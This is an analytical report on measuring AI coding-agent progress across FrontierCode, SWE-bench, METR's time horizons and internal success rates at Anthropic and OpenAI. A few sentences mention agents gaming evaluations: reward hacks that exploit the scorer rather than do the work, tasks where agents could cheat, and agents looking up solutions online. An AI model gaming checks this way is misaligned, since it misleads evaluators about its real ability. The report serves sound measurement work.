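|---|---|---|
| 50 hardest (Diamond) | 13% | 4% |
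| Next 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Remaining 50 | 87% | 79% |

Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model at the time, was 8 points behind on the easiest third of tasks, 27 points behind on the middle third and 9 points behind on the hardest third. Differences are largest on tasks of medium difficulty for the agents being compared, as the item response model predicts.

AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) reported on 20 June that the new Claude Fable 5 had scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main. It beat Opus 4.8 by 16 points on the 50 hardest tasks and by about 8 points on the next 50.

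Cognition then released version 1.1, which scores a run as zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Epoch AI lists only Main and Extended for this version. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 53.4% on Main by late July and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% by early October.

### Replacing a benchmark before it is full

When Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1, agents were still far from a perfect score, but their scores had become too close together to distinguish them well. Eight recent models all scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

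Version 2.0 also tests thoroughness more heavily. A request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent is expected to find and fix both.

Cognition gives scores on both versions for the eight models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −0.4 |
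| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −0.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −1.3 |

The drop comes from harder tasks and stricter grading. The new version also widened the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight scores from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

Scale AI had similarly introduced a harder set of 1,865 tasks a year earlier, when leading models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The solutions average 107 lines across four files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that the best model, GPT-5, passed only 23.3%.

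Agents have since closed much of that gap, though the reported gain depends on who runs the tests. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reported that the top score in September 2026 was 61.5% under Scale AI's standard conditions and 89.9% among results reported by model developers. The two scores come from different models as well as different set-ups, so the 28-point difference does not measure the effect of the set-up alone.

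### What the labels can be used for

Vals AI's results from July 2025 to September 2026 can be compared with each other because the tasks, labels and nearly all testing conditions stayed the same, though models may have seen the tasks in training.

The same difficulty label can mean different things in different benchmarks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 74% of the one-to-four-hour tasks in SWE-bench Verified but scored 13.4% on FrontierCode Diamond, though both sets are "hard". A curve for "hard tasks" that switched from the first set to the second that month would fall by about 60 percentage points. Moving the "hard" label to a new set each time agents master the old one can therefore hide years of progress.

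### Joining the curves

To make scores on old and new tasks comparable, an evaluator can run some of the same models on both, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Published results allow a rough estimate of how much harder the first version of FrontierCode Main is than SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 34.3% on FrontierCode Main, a drop of 2.7 in log-odds. Kimi K2.6 went from 76.2% to 16%, a drop of 2.8. The two estimates are close, although the models differ a lot in ability.

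Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3% on FrontierCode Main. As a check, adjusting that score by the average of the two drops gives a predicted 93% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with its actual score of 95%.

The same adjustment, applied in reverse, gives estimated FrontierCode Main scores for models that came out before FrontierCode existed. GPT-4o's 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 corresponds to about 3% on FrontierCode Main, and GPT-5's 69% in August 2025 corresponds to about 12%. The joined curve would then reach 46% in June 2026. The two estimates treat a rubric score as if it were a success rate. They also ignore differences in scaffolds and any advantage that newer models had from seeing SWE-bench Verified's tasks in training.

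A single adjustment does not always work. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, the drop in log-odds ranges from 0.4 for Opus 5.5 to 1.3 for Kimi K3, so the size of the adjustment depends on which model the evaluator uses to link the two versions. The slope in Epoch AI's formula allows for such differences, but estimating it requires several models of different abilities, and the estimate is unreliable for models much weaker or stronger than those.

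A better method is to estimate the difficulty of each task from agents' results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports an item response model fitted to the results of 134 agents on all 500 tasks. On a fifth of the results, held back as a test, the model predicted a higher chance of success for an attempt that succeeded than for one that failed about 94% of the time. If some of those agents also attempted the tasks of a newer benchmark, the same kind of model could place both benchmarks' tasks on one scale of difficulty. An evaluator could then define "easy" and "hard" as fixed ranges on that scale and keep those definitions as new tasks are added.

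Agents used to connect two benchmarks should have scores far from 0% and 100% on both, which rules out GPT-4o and Opus 5 for connecting SWE-bench Verified to FrontierCode 2.0. A chain of models from the years in between works better, although each link adds some error. Open-weight models are especially useful because anyone can still run them after a company withdraws its older products.

This would be cheap for short tasks. A full run of SWE-bench Verified would cost less than $1,000 at the $1.92 per task that Vals AI recorded for Opus 4.8. Large tasks can cost much more. In SWE-AGI, a single program for reading ZIP files cost $1,017 with Claude Opus 4.6.

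## Evidence from tasks timed on human experts

Linking old and new benchmarks requires agents that have attempted both. METR instead puts short and long tasks on one scale by timing skilled people on them, then reports each agent's time horizon. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

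Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, under the earlier title *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 very short tasks, HCAST has 157 in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench has 5 long ones in machine learning research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a time horizon from these tasks.

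METR first hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The professionals are new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

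METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a suitable scaffold for the agent, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, meaning runs that pass by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work, and rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR uses the item response model from earlier in which difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. For a task of length t,

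log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.69β. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

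The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The slope makes a large difference. All three agents below have a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| β | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 hour |
| 1.0 | 2.5 hours |
| 1.5 | 4 hours |

To estimate the interval around each horizon, METR randomly resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and repeats the fit on each sample.

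An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR examined tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent's runs on a task either all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent and the fitted success rates were right, the figure would be about 60%. Adding tasks would therefore improve the precision of the horizon estimates much more than adding runs on the same tasks.

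### The trend from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the others are estimates.

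METR then measured 14 models again. The table shows five of them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

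The oldest models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper, although the old and new trends are based on mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It also switched testing software, but that had little effect. On the original tasks, the switch lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 to 270 minutes.

| Period and suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
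|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original suite | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17-fold |

The intervals for the two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 overlap, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the two suites share most of their tasks. Each interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and replacing only part of the suite shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

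The enlarged suite also soon became too easy for the best agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She now called that forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate at face value because the benchmark was nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had also not published horizons for several strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so its record of the frontier has gaps.

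In November, METR published results that include far longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, states that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

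Newsroom America also reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is still unclear how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work of this kind.

### The 50% and 80% horizons as two frontiers

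Earlier sections track the success rate on fixed tasks. A time horizon is instead the task length at which a model reaches a given success rate. At any date, the 50% frontier is the longest 50% horizon of any model released by then, and the 80% frontier is the longest 80% horizon.

The 50% frontier suits someone who can easily check an agent's work and try again. Someone who can tolerate only one failure in five needs the 80% frontier, which covers much shorter tasks. METR does not report a 99% horizon. With a β of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of 6 minutes. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure that, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

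METR describes the trends in 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, but judging by individual models, the 50% horizon appears to have grown faster recently. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists both horizons for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. The last two columns apply METR's formula to each pair of horizons.

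| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted success, 15-minute task | Predicted success, 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 91% | 56% |

The 80% horizon grew about 3.5-fold from o3 to Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon grew almost eightfold. Part of the difference comes from the change of suite, because the figures for o3 and GPT-5 are from the original suite. On the January 2026 suite, o3's 50% horizon is about two hours, which would make the growth in the 50% horizon sixfold.

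These results suggest that agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. In log-odds, predicted success rose by 1.7 on 8-hour tasks and by 0.7 on 15-minute tasks. But the predictions come from fitted curves, and Opus 4.6's curve depends heavily on a few failures on very short tasks.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the 50% horizon

In its March 2026 note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

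A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, because the fitting method scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each result. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers the score by 0.7 points. At a predicted rate of 99.9%, a failure lowers it by 6.9 points, about as much as ten failures at 50%.

Flattening the curve changes its predictions at every task length. The table compares the two curves for Opus 4.6, assuming the second curve's 80% horizon is exactly 2 hours.

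| Human time | Actual results (β ≈ 0.6) | Short tasks counted as passed (β ≈ 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The curves cross at a task length of about 5 hours. The flatter curve is higher on longer tasks, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length, but it is lower on shorter tasks, so it drops below 80% at a shorter one. Failures on one-minute tasks thus make the agent look better at day-long ones. Results on very long tasks would normally hold the curve down there, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. METR saw a large drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

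With the short tasks counted as passed, Opus 4.6's gain over o3 in log-odds is about 1.6 on both 15-minute and 8-hour tasks. This favours Opus 4.6 on short tasks, because o3's failures there still count. Even so, progress appears faster on hard tasks than on easy ones largely because of how the curve fits a small number of short tasks.

Those failures did happen, and a team that delegates many small jobs would notice them. The problem is that a single straight line in log-odds has to describe both occasional failures on trivial tasks and the difficulty of day-long tasks. Reporting the observed pass rate for each range of task lengths avoids this problem, because a failure on a one-minute task then affects only the shortest group.

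### Other curves and other tasks

METR tried about ten other ways to fit the data. Some use curves that allow more failures on short tasks, such as a logistic curve with a reliability ceiling of 99.5% or the Weibull curve. Others give less weight to surprising results or average the success rate over tasks of similar length. One keeps the logistic curve but gives every model the same slope.

The table shows four of the results for Opus 4.6. METR reports the horizons after correcting for errors in the human times, and the percentage change the correction made. The uncorrected figures are calculated from these.

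| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with its own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard, with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 7 h 4 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 6 h 49 min |
| Standard, with a shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 51 min |

The 99.5% ceiling shortens the 50% horizon by less than an hour, whereas counting the short tasks as passed shortened it by three hours. Opus 4.6 therefore probably failed short tasks more than 0.5% of the time, the rate implied by the ceiling.

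To find out which curve predicts best, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. The Weibull curve and most versions of the standard one did about equally well, so this test doesn't show which of those shapes is right. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. The likely reason is that a slope estimated from one model's results contains more noise than useful information.

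With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 19% in METR's fit, so the two horizons grow at the same rate by assumption. Since this assumption improves the predictions, the data give no firm evidence that the horizons grow at different rates. But with so few tasks, a modest real difference could easily go unnoticed.

METR's own fits made the slopes too flat until March 2026, because the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes. METR had not intended the penalty to have much effect, but removing it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The horizons in the January table predate this correction.

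The choice of tasks can affect the estimated horizon even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5.

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
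| Solve programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 may have done well on public tasks because it saw them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks, so METR thinks the results are probably genuine. Even so, a handful of tasks accounts for almost five hours of the model's horizon. For most other models, removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5–10%.

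### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the task times used to calculate it. Using tasks that several people completed, METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Expert estimates are less accurate, with 80% within a factor of 4.

Errors in the listed times bias the horizons even if the times are as likely to be too high as too low. The tasks with the longest listed times tend to be those whose times are too high. Some of the "16-hour" tasks an agent passes may take people only 8 hours, which makes the agent's 50% horizon too long. When an agent fails a hard task whose listed time is too short, the failure is counted as one on an easy task, which shortens the agent's 80% horizon.

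METR estimated the effect of noise in the task times by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The last column of the table of curves shows the results. For the standard curve, the correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raises its 80% horizon by 9%. The corrected 50% horizons for the four curves all lie between about 7 and 8 hours, so much of the disagreement between the curves may come from noise in the times. The correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which treats every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, reduces recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

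Leaving out failed human attempts may bias the horizons in the opposite direction. If only the fastest half of the people finish a task, their average time understates how long it would take a typical professional. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another LessWrong post, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, they would be off by a factor of 2.3.

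The trend is much less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the listed times. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every listed time were half the true time, every horizon would double, but the trend would keep the same slope.

An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated doubling time. METR may have assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than their listed times. METR would then be underestimating recent models' horizons more than older models', and the real doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

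### Similar difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's chart gives equal space to each doubling of the horizon, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) tested whether these steps are equally difficult for AI agents, using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

The standard method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all models, whose slope can vary. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For the agents, a typical 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a typical 3-minute one. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

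The new curve did better than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures of prediction error for task families left out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves. The finding therefore changes the early part of METR's trend much more than the recent part.

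Nguyen and Fithian also plot the estimated success rate, in log-odds, on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against each model's release date. These are easy-task and hard-task curves like those described earlier. The standard method spaces the curves evenly because it assumes a straight line. With the new method, the curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly merge. If an evaluator labelled 4-minute tasks easy and 15-minute tasks medium, the estimated success rates for the two groups would be almost the same.

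The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents did clearly worse on fixes that annotators expected to take 15 minutes to an hour than on shorter ones. But the longer band extends beyond the flat stretch, which could explain some of the difference.

Their method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on human time. When they rescaled the scores to match METR's chart as closely as possible, the two were almost identical. METR's horizons therefore seem to rank and space the models sensibly. The conversion of ability into minutes and hours is doubtful, though, and those times are what most readers take from the chart.

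That conversion is least certain for very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty need not keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than those in the suite. If another flat stretch begins beyond a day, horizons could jump from one day to several with little improvement in the agents. A steep stretch would make steady improvement look like a slowdown.

### Testing the constant failure rate

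If an agent's chance of failing were the same for every minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons are all shorter than that.

| Model | 80% horizon at a constant rate | Measured 80% horizon | Measured share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min | 10% |

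The low figure for Opus 4.6 comes partly from its failures on short tasks. Counting those tasks as passed raises its share to about 22%, the same as o3's, while using the shared slope gives 19%. Correcting the standard curve for noise in the human times gives 17%. None of these adjustments brings the share close to 32%. To fit the horizons of o3 and GPT-5, the Weibull model would need a shape parameter of about 0.7, meaning the failure rate falls as tasks get longer.

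The falling failure rate may come from differences between tasks, as in the earlier example of treacherous and straightforward ones. GPT-5's results near its 50% horizon support this explanation. If GPT-5 had an even chance of passing each task of about two hours, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them. In METR's data, GPT-5 either passed all six runs or failed all six on about two-thirds of these tasks. Tasks that take people the same time therefore differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5, which would make the suite-wide curve flatter than the constant-rate model predicts even if the failure rate never changed within a task.

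## Evidence from coding agents at work inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies give coding agents whatever work comes up. Anthropic and OpenAI have sorted records of this work by difficulty and published success rates. These rates cover real jobs that aren't in any benchmark, but they are harder to interpret than benchmark scores because the tasks change from month to month and the companies use a language model to judge which attempts succeeded.

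### Anthropic's four tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 chart shows success rates for its staff's Claude Code sessions, sorted into the four tiers from trivial to open-ended. The models range from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 and include Claude Mythos Preview while access was still internal. A Claude model judges which sessions clearly succeeded without corrections.

The text accompanying the chart gives figures only for the open-ended tier. Claude succeeded in 76% of open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so the rate in November 2025 was about 26%.

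One open-ended task began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that triggered the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

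The success rate for sessions could be higher or lower than the one-shot rate, because a session can include several exchanges. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 users, and a typical session had about four exchanges. Users can guide the work without correcting it, for example by writing "now add tests" after the agent finishes a job. But a session with four requests also has more chances to go wrong than a session with one.

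### The same gain on easier work

A rise from 26% to 76% is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. The table shows how the same gain would change success rates in tiers that started higher.

| Rate before | Rate after | Failures per 1,000, before | Failures per 1,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 76% | 740 | 240 |
| 80% | 97.3% | 200 | 27 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 100 | 12 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 50 | 6 |

An easy tier that started at 90% would gain less than 9 points, so a nearly flat line for trivial tasks would not be evidence that progress on them had stalled.

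A large company has enough sessions to measure small changes in success rates near 100%. Telling 98.8% from 98% takes roughly 1,000 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 194 in its band of shortest tasks. But the extra precision helps little if the judge makes mistakes more often than the agent does.

### OpenAI's rates by estimated human time

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) groups tasks done by OpenAI's researchers by how long they would take a person. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It used an "agentic classifier", a model that can take several steps to investigate a task before labelling it. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the time bands.

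Over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. If agents succeeded on 60% of all tasks in that band, for example, fewer than 30% would be one-shot successes.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. The exclusion probably removes more open-ended work than routine work, since tests can show whether a bug fix worked but not whether an investigation succeeded. The remaining tasks would then be more like those in benchmarks.

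The September chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This prevents one researcher's heavy use from determining a rate, though a rate based on 50 sessions is still imprecise.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November. Its main comparison counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, which is close to one-shot success. The rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

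| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

The gains are almost equal in percentage points, at 23 and 22. The longer tasks gained slightly more in log-odds, but each rate would have to be based on about 1,700 tasks for such a small difference to be convincing. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so evaluators shouldn't add these rates to the September chart.

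These rates seem far below what METR's time horizons suggest. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, yet months later OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves. This may be partly because the hours represent different people's time. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a two-to-four-hour task could take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours.

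The classifier's estimates of human time could also drift as agents improve. If the classifier sees how the agent worked before making an estimate, it may give shorter times for tasks the agent finished quickly and longer times for tasks the agent struggled with. With better agents, tasks would then move into shorter time bands even though the work was no easier. An evaluator can prevent this by having the classifier estimate the time from only the request and the original code.

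### Monitoring training runs and writing serving code

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

That gap is 2.4 in log-odds, slightly more than the gain on Anthropic's open-ended tier in six months. Task length may explain some of it, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. Serving code is also demanding because it has to be both correct and fast.

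According to the summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But the other 25% is a one-shot success rate, so some of the tasks counted as failures may have succeeded after a person stepped in, as many of the longer tasks in the September data did.

With a gap this wide, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. Suppose 30% of an agent's tasks involve monitoring and the rest involve serving code. At these success rates, the overall rate is 41%. If monitoring grows to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 57%, although the agent is no better at either kind of task.

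### When people delegate harder work

An agent can improve while its success rate falls. Suppose a company's "substantial" tier contains moderate tasks (difficulty 3 in the item response model) and hard ones (difficulty 6). Between January and June, the agent's ability rises from 4 to 5, and staff respond by giving it more of the hard tasks.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's ability | 4 | 5 |
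| Moderate tasks delegated | 90 | 40 |
| Success on moderate tasks | 73% | 88% |
| Hard tasks delegated | 10 | 60 |
| Success on hard tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Success in the whole tier | 67% | 51% |

The agent's success rate rose by 15 points on both kinds of task, but the tier's overall success rate fell by 16 points. On January's mix of tasks, the June agent would have scored 82%.

The success rate can also rise when the agent hasn't improved. Suppose the agent's ability stays at 4, but staff who used to delegate equal numbers of moderate and hard tasks learn to keep most of the hard ones for themselves. If the mix becomes 90 moderate and 10 hard, the success rate rises from 43% to 67%. This increase is about as large as the gain OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures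 don't isolate a change in capability.

However, changes in delegation are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's gain. If the agents had not improved at all, a 50-point rise would mean that at least half the work in the open-ended tier had been replaced in six months. Replacing half would be enough only if the agents always failed the tasks that were dropped and always passed the ones that replaced them. For OpenAI's two-to-four-hour band, the same calculation gives a minimum of 23%, which is easier to believe.

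### How the delegated work has changed

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

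OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. Sorting tasks by human time accounts for the added length, because longer tasks move to a longer band, but it does not account for tasks that become harder without becoming longer. Within a band, more monitoring would tend to raise the success rate and vaguer requests would tend to lower it. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

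The amount of delegated work has also grown quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, which includes failed attempts. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. Given this growth, many of the tasks researchers delegated in October may be of kinds they did not delegate at all in March.

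Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure comes from an index that weights tasks by how long they take people, and some of the index's ratings come from Claude. The index measures how much work agents take on, so it could rise even if their success rate on a typical delegated task fell.

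Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions gives a more detailed picture of changes among Claude Code users generally.

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% of sessions | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing and data analysis | about 10% | about 20% |

The study also estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% over the seven months. It rose by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so the increase was not only due to a shift toward more expensive kinds of work. The estimates are coarse, but if more expensive jobs are harder, people were giving Claude harder jobs. Success rates in sessions that produced code still rose, so that rise may understate how much the agents improved.

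### Better instructions

People may also get better at instructing agents. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The study then compared sessions that matched on month, kind of work, subject, estimated value and the user's broad occupational group. Novices reached "verified success", the study's strictest measure, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

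The difference between novices and the rest is 0.8 to 1.0 in log-odds, close to OpenAI's gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. But the gap between intermediate users and experts was small, and few researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic are likely to be novices at their own jobs, so greater knowledge of the subject probably explains little of the gains at those companies. Greater skill with agents may explain more. Engineers can learn to mention the right files, say which tests matter and split up an awkward job, and the expertise rating only partly captures these habits.

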